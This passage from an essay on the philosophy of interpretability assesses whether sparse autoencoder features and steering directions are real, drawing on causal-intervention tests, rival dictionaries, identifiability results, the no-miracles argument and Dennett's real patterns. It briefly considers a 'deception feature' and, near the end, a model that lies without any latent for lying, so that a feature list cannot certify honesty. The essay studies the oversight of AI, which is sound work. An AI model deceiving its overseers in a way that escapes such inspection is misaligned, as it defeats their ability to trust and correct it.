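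These fractions are imprecise because they come from only 148 pairs. All four are compatible with no effect, but the 95% intervals extend as high as 0.39, so a latent might carry a third of the contrast. Editing at several tokens might also transfer more than editing at one.

A larger experiment weakens the case for the known-entity latent. Che and Li collected 500 pairs of questions that differ only in the name they use for something, such as "What genre is *Battlefield Play4Free*?" and "What genre is BFP4F?" Using the more common name raised accuracy by 11.2 percentage points and increased the latent's value. Copying all the layer's activations at that token from the common-name question into the rare-name one raised accuracy by 10.6 points, but copying only the latent's value lowered it by 0.2 points. The activations at that token therefore contain information that helps the model answer,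 but the latent doesn't carry it.

When a direction matters, setting it to a value it naturally takes can have a large effect. Che and Li fitted a direction for refusing instructions, and setting it to its average value on refusals raised refusals by 29 percentage points on 100 new prompts. The weak results for the entity latents are therefore not explained by the method being unable to detect effects.

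### When installation and removal disagree

The entity latents might fail because the autoencoder captured the variable badly, even though the model tracks whether it knows a name. To check this, Che and Li subtracted the average activations on known names from the average on unknown ones and tested the resulting direction in Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct. They also ran a test called downstream rescue, in which they edited an earlier layer to change both the direction's value and the behaviour, then restored the value in a later layer and measured how much of the original behaviour returned.

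| Candidate | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity latent, Gemma | 0.12 | 0.07 | Not tested |
| Known-entity latent, Gemma | 0.05 | 0.20 | Not tested |
| Known-unknown direction, Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Known-unknown direction, Llama | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Agreement features, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

In Llama, giving a known name the feature value of an unknown one makes the model decline almost as often as it does for unknown names, but removing that value from unknown names has little effect on how often it declines. Gemma shows the opposite pattern.

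If a network holds two copies of the same information, adding the feature to one copy can change the model's behaviour when removing it from one copy does not, or the reverse. Suppose both copies are 1 for unknown names and 0 for known ones. If the model declines to answer when at least one copy is 1, setting one copy to 1 for a known name makes it decline, but setting one copy to 0 for an unknown name changes nothing, because the other copy is still 1. If the model declines only when both copies are 1, setting one to 0 for an unknown name makes it answer, but setting one to 1 for a known name changes nothing.

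Needing both copies also fits Gemma's low rescue score. The explanation that either copy is enough fits Llama less well, because restoring one copy after an upstream edit should then bring the behaviour back, but it recovered only 26% of the edit's effect (interval 12% to 40%). Che and Li suggest that later parts of the network may compensate for an edit, as earlier ablation studies found, which would make the removal and rescue scores too low.

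### A case where the tests agree

The last row of the table concerns the choice between "is" and "are". Marks, Rager and colleagues identified 147 sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-70M that affect whether the verb agrees with the subject. Che and Li tested them together on nouns that the earlier study hadn't used, in pairs such as "The nurse" and "The nurses".

They measured behaviour as the score of the singular verb minus the score of the plural verb. This difference averaged 4.10 after singular subjects and −3.21 after plural ones. Copying the features' values from the singular sentences into the plural ones raised it from −3.21 to 3.71, and the singular verb then scored higher in 229 of 232 pairs. Copying the values the other way lowered it from 4.10 to −2.85. In a similar experiment, random sets of features with the same size and frequency changed the difference by less than 0.7.

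The results of reading, removing and interchanging the features agree here. The copied values could only have this effect if they differed between singular and plural subjects, so the features carry information about grammatical number, and the model's choice of verb depends on that information.

The result supports the set of latents as a whole, not any single one. The features come from all six layers of a very small model, and the earlier study had already selected them for their effect on this behaviour. The upstream edit in the rescue test was also weak, lowering the difference by 1.21 out of a natural contrast of 7.32, so the rescue score of 0.88 is little evidence about the rest of that contrast.

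### Information that researchers can read but not control

Steering can fail even when researchers can read a lot of information from the same activations. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model, as it moved through a grid with walls, a key and a locked door. At many points in its reasoning, they forced it to choose among left, right, up and down, and recorded the probability of each. They then trained a readout on the activations of up to 12 of the latest reasoning tokens to predict how decisive the model was, meaning how concentrated the probability was on one action.

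On new trajectories, the readout's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.771 with the measured decisiveness, where 1 means a perfect ordering. A baseline that used only the length of the reasoning reached 0.644, so part of the readout's success may come from detecting how far the model has got in its reasoning. When Okcu and colleagues added a direction associated with a particular action, the model switched to that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as when they added a random direction of the same length.

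The failure of steering doesn't show that the model doesn't use what the readout detects, because the readout predicts how decisive the model is, while the steering was meant to change which action it chooses. A model can be as sure when it chooses left as when it chooses right. Okcu and colleagues warn that their results show only that the edits they tried don't reliably control the action, and that they had no direction known to work in this model as a comparison. Replacing all the activations in the 12-token window worked better, redirecting the model to the intended action in 20.8% of cases.

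Changing the text had a much larger effect. Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence into the reasoning that named the model's second choice as the correct move. The model always switched to that move when it had given its original choice a probability below 0.7, and it still switched in 62.5% of cases when that probability was at least 0.95. Perhaps a small edit to recent activations fails because the model can still use the earlier reasoning, which the edit leaves unchanged.

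### Steering close to the output

What a successful steering experiment shows also depends on where in the network researchers steer. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) found a direction in Qwen 3.5-2B that separates English from Chinese text. Adding five times the average difference between the two languages at layer 18 of 24 made 99.4% of the characters in answers to English prompts Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random direction of the same length.

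Removing the direction gave different results. Answers to Chinese prompts were normally 89% Chinese. This share didn't change when Srivastav removed the direction from an early or middle layer, but it fell to 18% when he removed it from the last one. Adding half of the natural difference to English prompts at that layer was also enough to produce 98% Chinese, although steering there often made the text repetitive. The model seems to depend on the direction in the last layer, but this could be because the direction raises the scores of Chinese tokens just before the model picks one, and not because the model uses it to decide which language to write in.

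*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) describes a case where researchers could easily mistake such an effect for better reasoning. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to classify whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. It almost always answered that the sentence follows, even for "Alice is married to Bob" and "Alice is married to Alice", and it recognised none of 4,957 contradictions. Yuan and Vlachos computed a steering vector at layer 13 of 16 from the model's successes and failures. When they applied it only to the kinds of question the model got wrong, accuracy on those questions rose to 100%.

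They then applied the same vector to questions that the model already answered correctly, such as whether "Bob is a friend of Alice" follows from "Alice is a friend of Bob". Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now labelled 298 of 500 valid inferences as contradictions. On the tasks where they compared the two, adding a constant to the score of the word "contradiction" gave the same results as steering. Steering only at the final answer worked as well as steering throughout, while steering only during the reasoning had no effect.

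Random vectors of the same length didn't change the answers. From that comparison alone, a researcher would have concluded that the vector was specific to recognising contradictions, when it was specific to the word. Yuan and Vlachos also claim that no steering strength repairs the failures without damaging the correct answers. One of their tables casts doubt on this, since it shows 100% accuracy on the original benchmark at strengths from 0.25 to 1.0. Accuracy falls to 40.4% at a strength of 1.5, and a weaker edit may do less harm.

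### Harding's conditions for representation

A direction can therefore carry information that the network doesn't use, and it can control an output without carrying the information in its label. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding gives three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input:

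- **Information.** The pattern carries information about the property. Researchers can test this by training a probe and trying it on new inputs.
- **Use.** The network uses that information to do its task. If researchers remove the information, the network should do worse.
- **Misrepresentation.** The pattern can be wrong about an input. If researchers make it indicate a property that the input doesn't have, the network should behave as if the input had that property.

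A feature can meet either of the first two conditions without meeting the other. The known-entity latent met the information condition fairly well, but setting it to its value for a common name didn't help Gemma answer questions that used a rare name. The steering vector for contradictions strongly affects the answers, but this doesn't show that its value tracks whether two sentences contradict each other.

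Whether a network uses some information also depends on the task. In three cases that Okcu and colleagues describe, the model correctly answered that a wall blocked its chosen direction and moved that way anyway. It used the information to answer the question but apparently not to choose the action.

Harding includes misrepresentation because carrying information isn't enough for representation. Smoke carries information about fire, but smoke without a fire doesn't misrepresent anything. A map that puts a bridge in the wrong place does misrepresent it, because people rely on the map to show where things are.

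Interchange interventions can test this condition by causing the network to make mistakes. After Che and Li copied the features' values from "The nurse" into "The nurses", Pythia gave "is" a higher probability than "are", as if the subject were singular. Steering can also cause mistakes, but if it pushes the network's activations far outside their natural range, it is hard to tell whether the network is mistaken or just malfunctioning.

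Mistakes that a model makes without intervention would provide a further test. Suppose a model sometimes continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". If it represents the subject's number along some direction, the value along that direction should tend to be plural when the model makes this mistake and singular when it doesn't. If the value is singular in both cases, the mistake must come from somewhere else.

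Whether a latent's activity is an error depends on its label. If the latent is supposed to represent plural subjects, its activity on "The bus" is an error. If it is supposed to represent nouns that end in "s", the same activity is correct, and so is inactivity on "The children". Removing the latent might change the verb under either label, so researchers need to test both kinds of noun to tell which label is right, just as they needed "coffin" to see that a supposed coffee latent tracked the letters "coff".

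### What counts as intervening on a feature

When researchers add a vector to a layer, everyone can agree on what they did. Saying that they "increased the model's deception feature" is a further claim, because it connects the action to a variable in a causal model of the network. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) examines what that connection requires. The paper is about causal models in general, so applying it to steering is an extrapolation.

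They begin with a dialogue in which Omar has measured two quantities, A and B, and Sofia tells him that A causes B. She predicts that setting B to 5 won't change A. Omar does something that makes B equal to 5, but A changes too. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well and should try again. When he finally sets B to 5 without changing A, she takes it as proof that she was right. But she would have rejected any other result, so the experiment couldn't have shown her wrong.

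A researcher who claims to have found a deception feature could make the same mistake. If steering produces gibberish, she says the edit was too strong. If it changes nothing, she says it was too weak, and if the model starts writing fiction, she says the edit also affected a different feature. Each explanation might be true, but if she counts an edit as an intervention on the deception feature only when the model lies afterwards, no result can count against her label.

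Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this circularity is hard to avoid. They list four requirements that all seem reasonable:

- If an action has exactly the results that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- One action can't count as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions are under discussion.
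- An action that creates new dependencies between the variables doesn't count as an intervention.

Anyone who accepts all four requirements must interpret actions as Sofia does, at least for actions that change the measured variables. An action then counts as an intervention if and only if it has the predicted results, and every causal model that fits the ordinary data passes every experiment. Avoiding this requires giving up one of the requirements. For example, one could decide in advance that an action counts as an intervention on a single variable, even if a more complicated intervention would fit its results better.

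They also show how one label can cover several interventions. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. In their simplified example, a person's heart disease score is on average twice their LDL minus their HDL. Raising total cholesterol by 1 through LDL raises the expected score by 2, while doing so through HDL lowers it by 1. A causal model fitted to the ordinary data on total cholesterol and heart disease predicts a rise of 0.5. "Raise total cholesterol by 1" is therefore too vague a description of an intervention for any single prediction to be correct.

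Che and Li found a similar problem with the agreement features. They tried to set the features in Pythia to the same values in two ways. The first method added the features' directions to the activations. The second searched for a change that made the autoencoder's encoder return almost exactly the requested values. The second method set the features more accurately, but it scored lower on installation (0.80 versus 0.95) and rescue (0.56 versus 0.88). Later layers take the activations as input, not the encoder's output, so two edits that produce the same encoder output can have different effects on the network.

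Researchers therefore need to decide before the experiment which edits will count as changing the feature. Che and Li recommend specifying the representation, the layer, the tokens, how the value will be written and the behaviour to measure. Deciding what counts is harder when the feature has a label such as "honesty". Jørgensen and colleagues point out that people use several training methods to try to make language models more honest, and that there is no shared intuition about whether these are all the same intervention.

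### The direction, its use and its label

Interpretability researchers already use directions the way Hacking required. Lindsey added the direction for "dust" to Claude's activations to test whether the model could report an injected thought. This let him study introspection without settling what features are. Entity realism therefore supports the belief that such a direction has reliable effects in the networks and layers where researchers have tested it. It doesn't support more than that, because the researcher supplied the added vector, and its effects don't show that the network has a mechanism for producing it.

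Evidence that the network itself uses the direction has to come from naturally occurring values, and the extent of that use can vary. The agreement features account for about 95% of the difference between singular and plural subjects. On current evidence, the unknown-entity latent accounts for about a tenth of the difference between known and unknown names. A low score from a single edit doesn't prove that the network ignores a variable, since the network may have a second copy of the variable or compensate for its loss.

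Strong evidence that a model uses a feature can still leave it unclear what the feature represents. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Xeno-Interpretability* that researchers could locate a representation, manipulate it and measure its effects without having any human concept for what it represents. They offer this as a possibility, and whether any language model contains such a representation is an open question. Familiar concepts can also be hard to tell apart. If a latent controls the choice between "is" and "are", further steering on "The nurse" and "The nurses" won't show whether to label it "plural" or "ends in s", because both labels predict the same results for those two subjects.

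## Rival sets of features for the same network

Two labels, such as "plural" and "ends in s", can fit the same evidence about a latent. Two different sets of latents, called dictionaries, can also describe the same layer about equally well. Philosophers call a theory underdetermined when the evidence fits a rival theory just as well. If two dictionaries are underdetermined in this way, good labels and accurate reconstructions can't show that either one contains the features the network uses.

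### Training the same autoencoder twice

An autoencoder's weights start out as random numbers determined by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders that differed only in their seeds. Both had 32,768 latents and learned from the same eight billion tokens, in the same order, at one layer of the language model Pythia 160M.

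The latents in a dictionary have no meaningful order, so Paulo and Belrose paired each latent in one autoencoder with one in the other, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once for the rows of the encoder and once for the dictionary directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each pairing. Only 42% of the latents met this standard. For two autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on the larger model Llama 3 8B, 30% did.

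A realist could reply that the network has one long list of features and that each training run finds a different part of it. In the simplest version of this reply, a run is equally likely to find any feature on the list. Each new run would then miss 58% of the latents in the first, and the chance that eight further runs all miss the same latent would be 0.58⁸, or about 1.3%. But when Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders, about 35% of the latents in each appeared in none of the other eight.

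The list would therefore have to include many features that autoencoders seldom find. Some results fit this. The least active latents were the least likely to recur, and longer training increased the overlap. But a fair number of unshared latents were often active, and larger dictionaries overlapped less, although one might expect them to cover more of the list.

The unshared latents aren't all noise. Latents that recurred in more runs had better label scores on average, but many that appeared only once also scored well. One of these was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 on new texts, where guessing would score about 0.5. The closest match in the other autoencoder had a cosine similarity of 0.10 to it and was active on fragments of words. A researcher who trained only the second autoencoder would probably not have found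 the first latent.

Overlap also depends on the type of autoencoder. Those trained with a sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK autoencoders, and earlier studies of GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of latents recurred. Yet TopK autoencoders did best when Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders could recover known directions. Training can produce the same mistake every time, so stability alone isn't evidence of accuracy.

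### Dictionaries of different sizes

Researchers also have to choose how many latents a dictionary contains. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large enough dictionary would settle on one correct set. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones). They compared eight autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 latents on one layer of GPT-2 Small, and two on Gemma 2 2B.

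To test completeness, they added latents from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one. If adding a latent improved the reconstruction, it carried information the smaller autoencoder had missed. If the reconstruction got worse, the smaller autoencoder already represented that information and the addition duplicated it. For example, the autoencoder with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", but the autoencoder with 768 had nothing similar. On inputs where this latent was active, the smaller autoencoder's error rose by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the larger one.

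This result suits a realist, because a dictionary that adds missing features improves on the old one and needn't be a rival to it. Latents in a large dictionary that each resemble several latents in a small one are harder cases for the realist. Leask and colleagues illustrate them with an example from the researcher Lewis Smith, in which a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary could have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape. A larger one could have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square".

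The sparsity penalty favours the combinations. Suppose that "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1 and that both are present at strength 1. Two separate latents reconstruct the activations perfectly, with a penalty of 2λ. A single latent that points halfway between them does so too, at a strength of √2, so its penalty is about 1.41λ. Training can therefore produce nine latents even if the network computes colour and shape separately.

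Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training another autoencoder on the 49,152 dictionary directions of an existing one. This meta-autoencoder had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, the language model GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five candidates 73% of the time.

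These results suggest that many latents aren't atomic, but they could still be real, just as water is real even though it consists of hydrogen and oxygen. The meta-autoencoder also explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The remaining variance might include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists, and the network might use it. The parts also come from another sparse autoencoder, whose size the researchers had to choose too.

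Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They recommend trying dictionaries of several sizes and using whichever suits the task. They tested two fairly small models, and their dictionaries were all smaller than those Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude. But nothing in the results suggests that a larger dictionary would stop combining features.

### Several circuits for one answer

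Researchers who look for circuits can also end up with too many good candidates. Imagine a network that receives two numbers, A and B, each 0 or 1, and answers yes if they differ. It has four neurons:

- h₁ and h₃ both compute ReLU(A − B).
- h₂ and h₄ both compute ReLU(B − A).

The network answers yes if the sum of the four neurons exceeds 0.5. To identify a circuit, a researcher might choose a set of neurons, set the others to zero, and check that every answer stays the same. Any set that includes at least one of h₁ and h₃ and at least one of h₂ and h₄ passes this test. Nine of the 16 possible sets pass, and looking for the smallest doesn't identify a single circuit, because four of them have only two neurons.

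Each circuit also has several interpretations. One researcher could say that h₁ computes "A and not B", and another that it computes how far A exceeds B. The two descriptions agree whenever A and B are 0 or 1. An input of A = 1 and B = 0.5 would give h₁ a value of 0.5, which fits the second description better, but the network never receives such inputs in its task.

All nine circuits work because the network has two copies of each comparison, and they don't contradict one another. The only false claim is that one of them is the network's sole circuit.

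Two dictionaries may be compatible in the same way. Saying that a latent in either dictionary is active amounts to stating an inequality between activations, and two such statements can both be true. The dictionaries conflict only when someone also claims that one of them lists exactly the variables the network uses.

### When only one answer fits

Sometimes researchers can prove that a quantity is what statisticians call identifiable, meaning that the available evidence would determine it. Often the evidence determines only what Joshi and colleagues call an equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that nobody can tell apart with the tests at hand. They compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference.

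The earlier example of five features that share two activations shows how identification can fail. When features A and C are both on at strength 1, their directions add up to 0.62 times the direction of B. No measurement of the two activations can distinguish this case from one where only B is on, at strength 0.62. The sparsity penalty would favour B, even though A and C are the features that are on.

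Such cases cannot arise if at most k features are on at once and the spark of the set of directions exceeds 2k. The spark is the smallest number of directions in the set that are linearly dependent, meaning that one can multiply each by a nonzero number and get a sum of zero. If two different combinations of features produced the same activations, subtracting one from the other would give a sum of zero from at most 2k directions. This is impossible when the spark exceeds 2k, so only one combination fits. In the example with five features, any three directions are linearly dependent, so the spark is 3 and the guarantee holds only when one feature is on at a time.

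*Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves a related theorem about networks that learn to classify their inputs. If the true features meet the spark condition and several other assumptions hold, the network's activations determine which features are on and how strongly. This result might explain why sparse autoencoders have had some success.

But an autoencoder won't necessarily find a unique solution even when one exists. Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data should have met the spark condition easily. Random directions in a 100-dimensional space have a spark of 101, while 2k was about 40 because only about 20 features were on at a time. Most types of autoencoder still failed to find the features.

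*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) offers a possible reason. Finding the right combination of features is hard even when the dictionary is known, and the usual encoder may be too simple to do it. When activations are noisy, the dictionary must also meet stricter conditions, such as low mutual coherence, meaning that the highest absolute cosine between any two of its directions is small. It is poorly understood whether the dictionaries that autoencoders learn meet such conditions.

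A rough calculation suggests how demanding the conditions for a unique solution are. By a standard result from 2003, the solution is guaranteed to be unique if fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 features are on, where μ is the dictionary's coherence. One of the Gemma autoencoders that Leask and colleagues used has 16,384 directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions. The coherence of that many directions must be at least about 0.019, so the guarantee covers at most 26 active features. The autoencoder had about 43 active latents on an average token. The right combination could still be unique, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, but this result can't establish that it is.

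Other theorems also have conditions that real networks may not meet. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) cites a proof by Cui and colleagues that autoencoders recover extremely sparse features if the dot products between the features' directions are never positive. Any two directions must then be at least 90 degrees apart, so a layer with n activations has room for at most 2n of them, far fewer than the superposition hypothesis was meant to allow.

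Researchers can also make more features identifiable by collecting different data. Joshi and colleagues describe a method that learns from pairs of texts that differ in some unknown concepts. Under its assumptions, the method recovers the concepts that vary, but not their order or scale. But it can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the data.

All of these results depend on assumptions about the true features, such as how many are active at once. Researchers can't check those assumptions directly without already knowing the features. Sneed noticed the same circularity in measurements of force.

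### The no-miracles argument

A realist might object that proving uniqueness is too much to ask. Nobody has proved that atoms are the only possible explanation of chemistry, but chemists believe in them because theories about atoms work so well. Hilary Putnam turned this thought into the no-miracles argument, claiming that realism is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle.

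Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) apply this argument to neural networks in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists also had to posit before they could discover them. They hold that a mechanistic explanation must refer to real entities, but concede that there may be no direct test of whether a feature is real. They therefore adapt the no-miracles argument, first to machine learning models and then to researchers' explanations of those models.

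Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel defended in 2024 a version of the claim that a network's success shows that it represents the world accurately, for systems such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Even if they are right, the latents that researchers have labelled needn't be the representations responsible for the success. For example, a network could represent the Golden Gate Bridge accurately in a form that no dictionary of latents contains.

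For labelled features, the argument could run like this:

1. Explanations that use labelled features correctly predict what networks do on new texts and under interventions.
2. This success would be an extraordinary coincidence if the features weren't at least approximately real.
3. Therefore, the features are probably at least approximately real.

The claim about successful predictions holds for some features, such as the agreement features in Pythia, but has little support for others, such as the unknown-entity latent in Gemma. The argument can therefore support only the labelled features that have passed demanding tests.

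Whether their success would be a coincidence depends on how often features that aren't real pass the same test, and on what share of candidates are real (the base rate). Suppose real features pass 95% of the time and others 10%. If half of all candidates are real, a candidate that passes has about a 90% chance of being real. If 1 in 100 is real, the chance is about 9%. The philosopher Colin Howson objected in 2000 that the no-miracles argument ignores the base rate.

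Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann later replied that the overall rate of success in a field provides some of the missing information. In the example, if 60% of randomly chosen candidates pass, then (0.60 − 0.10)/(0.95 − 0.10), or about 59% of the candidates, must be real. Interpretability researchers could use this reply if they tested randomly chosen latents instead of reporting the most impressive ones. They would also need a test that false candidates seldom pass. Label scores aren't such a test, because Korznikov and colleagues found high scores even for many latents with untrained encoder directions.

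Rival dictionaries make the argument harder to apply. Suppose two dictionaries lead to equally good predictions but share only 42% of their latents. A realist can't explain the success of both by saying that each is the complete list of the network's features. The realist could more plausibly say that each contains part of the list, or believe only in the shared latents. But the shared latents could be combinations of features, such as "blue square", that the sparsity penalty produces in every run.

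Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network has a unique "ur-explanation", an idealised explanation of its behaviour in terms of the internal structures it has learned. They accept that researchers' explanations also depend on theory and on what the researchers want to know. Two rival dictionaries could then be imperfect versions of the same ur-explanation.

Researchers would need a way to compare each version with the ur-explanation to find out which is closer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful to the extent that the activations it implies at each layer match the network's. By this measure, two dictionaries with equally accurate reconstructions are equally faithful, whatever latents they contain. Researchers can use it to rule out dictionaries with inaccurate reconstructions, but not to determine which of two accurate ones lists the network's features.

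### Using features without believing in them

Yao and Hagar draw a more sceptical conclusion from non-uniqueness. In *Who Makes the Choice?* (2023), they discuss scientists who use neural networks to make discoveries, and contrast those who treat a network as a black box and use only its outputs with those who want to adopt the features it has captured. They distinguish mathematical, diagnostic and real-world features, and argue that scientists have to choose among many candidates with no unique answer. In a 2024 version of the argument, they conclude that scientists should use such features only as instruments.

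This conclusion is about what we can learn about the world from a network, so it doesn't directly answer whether the network has the feature. Suppose a network diagnoses pneumonia partly by recognising which hospital took an X-ray. The network could really compute and use a variable for the hospital, but a doctor would be wrong to treat that variable as a fact about pneumonia. Instrumentalism would therefore be good advice for the doctor even though it described the network poorly.

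The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave a more general reason to withhold belief. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), he answered the no-miracles argument by pointing out that scientists abandon theories that fail, so it's no miracle that the ones they keep succeed, whether or not they are true. Interpretability researchers make a similar selection when they discard latents that nobody can label.

Van Fraassen called his view constructive empiricism. On this view, a theory about electrons makes a true or false claim about electrons, but science aims only for empirical adequacy. A theory is empirically adequate if everything it implies about observable things is true, including things nobody has yet observed. To accept a theory is to believe that it is empirically adequate and to use it in one's work, so scientists can accept a theory about electrons and remain agnostic about whether electrons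 exist.

Joshi and colleagues come close to this view of autoencoders. They describe identifiability as a question about what researchers can recover, "not about what entities exist". They think the usual evidence shows that an autoencoder has found a sparse set of directions that reconstructs the activations well, but not that these directions correspond to a unique set of concepts. A constructive empiricist could accept the autoencoder on this basis and stay agnostic about features.

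How much a constructive empiricist has to believe depends on what counts as observable. Van Fraassen called something observable if people in the right place could perceive it without instruments. Jupiter's moons are observable because astronauts could see them from nearby, but a particle that leaves a trail in a cloud chamber is not. By this standard, people can observe the text on a screen but not an activation. A constructive empiricist would have to be agnostic about whether an activation was really 3.2, which would leave interpretability researchers with hardly anything to study.

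If everything one can read out with the network's weights counts as observable instead, the standard of empirical adequacy becomes too strict. A dictionary would have to reproduce every activation exactly to meet it, and none does. A plain list of the activations meets it but doesn't mention features. Constructive empiricists could accept dictionaries that are adequate within some margin of error, but many rival dictionaries would qualify.

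This broader meaning also weakens the reason for agnosticism. Van Fraassen's doubts concerned things that nobody could perceive, while a direction is a list of numbers that anyone with the weights can read. Whether the network uses that direction is still in dispute, and the answer depends on what would happen if someone changed its value. Researchers can make many of these changes and observe the results. They can't test every text, but constructive empiricists allow general beliefs about salt even though chemists can't test every sample.

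### Two patterns in the same dots

Daniel Dennett's essay "Real Patterns" (1991) suggests that researchers may not have to choose between rival dictionaries. Dennett was writing about beliefs, which he considered real in the way that patterns are, so applying his view to features is an extrapolation. He held that a pattern is real if it allows a more efficient description of the data than a list of every item, whether or not anyone has noticed it.

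His example is a picture made of ten rows of 90 dots. In each row, ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, so the picture shows a row of black and white blocks. A random process then changes some of the dots. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. If the person who receives the description already knows the pattern, the sender only has to say which dots are exceptions. When a share p of the dots are exceptions, the best code needs on average about

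900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits.

| Share of exceptions | Number of exceptions | Bits needed | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 90 | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 225 | 730 | 170 |
| 50% | 450 | 900 | 0 |

At 1%, even a simple code needs few bits. Ten bits are enough to give the position of any dot, so nine exceptions would take 90 bits. At 50%, knowing the pattern doesn't help, because each dot is as likely to break the pattern as to follow it.

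If the receiver doesn't know the pattern, the sender must describe it too. At 25% noise, the pattern is real by Dennett's standard only if that description takes fewer than 170 bits. This requirement stops people from inventing a pattern to fit the data. Someone could invent a pattern that fits any 900 dots exactly, but describing it would normally take 900 bits.

Dennett argued that two people can see different patterns in the same data, each with its own exceptions. Both could make money by betting on what comes next, and there might be no further fact about which pattern is the real one. For example, suppose one pattern is wrong about 90 of 900 dots and another is wrong about a different 90. Each description needs 422 bits, so both patterns are real.

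However, someone who knows both patterns can describe the dots more briefly, in only 180 bits. The patterns agree on 720 dots and are always right about them. They disagree on the other 180, where one extra bit per dot shows which pattern is right. So a pattern can be real even though a better one exists, and rivals that seem equally good may each capture part of the better one. Leask and colleagues found something similar when they improved a small autoencoder by adding latents from a larger one.

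Dennett's standard suits autoencoders, which describe a layer by a few latents and the remaining error. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also identify structure with compressibility, though they add that compressing a computer file doesn't help anyone understand its contents. Explained variance carries some weight under this standard, and trained autoencoders clearly explain more variance than ones with random parts. But the standard is little help in choosing between good dictionaries, because the length of a description depends on the language it is written in.

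Leask and colleagues' results for GPT-2 Small provide an example. The autoencoder with 98,304 latents had an average squared error of 1.14, compared with 2.72 for the one with 768. If the errors follow bell curves of equal width across the layer's 768 activations, the larger dictionary saves about

768 × ½ log₂(2.72/1.14) ≈ 480 bits per token.

But the larger dictionary used about 44 latents per token and the smaller one about 35. Identifying the active latents among so many more candidates takes about 350 extra bits, and the sender must also give the strengths of the nine additional latents. At 8 bits per strength, the total is about 420 extra bits and the larger dictionary still gives the shorter description, but at 16 bits the total is about 490 and the smaller dictionary does.

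A full description must also include the dictionary. The larger one has 97,536 more directions, each with 768 numbers. At 8 bits per number, that adds about 600 million bits, which would take about ten million tokens to offset at a saving of 60 bits per token. Which dictionary gives the better description could therefore depend on the amount of text, with the larger one better for a whole library but worse for a single book.

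A critic could go further and invent a language that describes one particular arrangement of 900 random-looking dots with a single symbol. Mathematicians showed in the 1960s that switching from one general-purpose language to another changes the length of the shortest description by no more than a fixed amount, however much data there is. That amount can determine whether 900 dots have a short description, but it can't cancel out a large saving on each of a billion tokens. Dennett's standard can therefore show that both dictionaries are far better than no dictionary, but not which is better when their savings are nearly equal.

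This is a problem for anyone who wants a complete inventory of a network's features. According to Paulo and Belrose, many researchers hoped to list all of a model's features and use the list to check, for instance, that the model will never lie. Following Smith, they point out that this hope seems to presuppose a unique, objective way of dividing the network into features. Smith criticised such assumptions in a 2024 post, calling them "the strong feature hypothesis". He was later the first author of Google DeepMind's report of negative results for sparse autoencoders, although those results concern whether the autoencoders are useful, not whether the features they find are unique.

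The strong hypothesis can be false even if many features are real. On Dennett's view, two dictionaries could both describe real patterns without either being the definitive list of the network's features. A researcher who found no latent for lying in one dictionary couldn't conclude that the model never lies, because the other dictionary might contain such a latent.

A model could also lie without any such latent. In an example of Dennett's, a chess program's designer criticised a rival program by saying that it thinks it should get its queen out early. The description was useful to opponents, but the program contained no such rule. The habit came from many other rules combined. If a language model's dishonesty arose this way, even a complete list of the model's features wouldn't include it.
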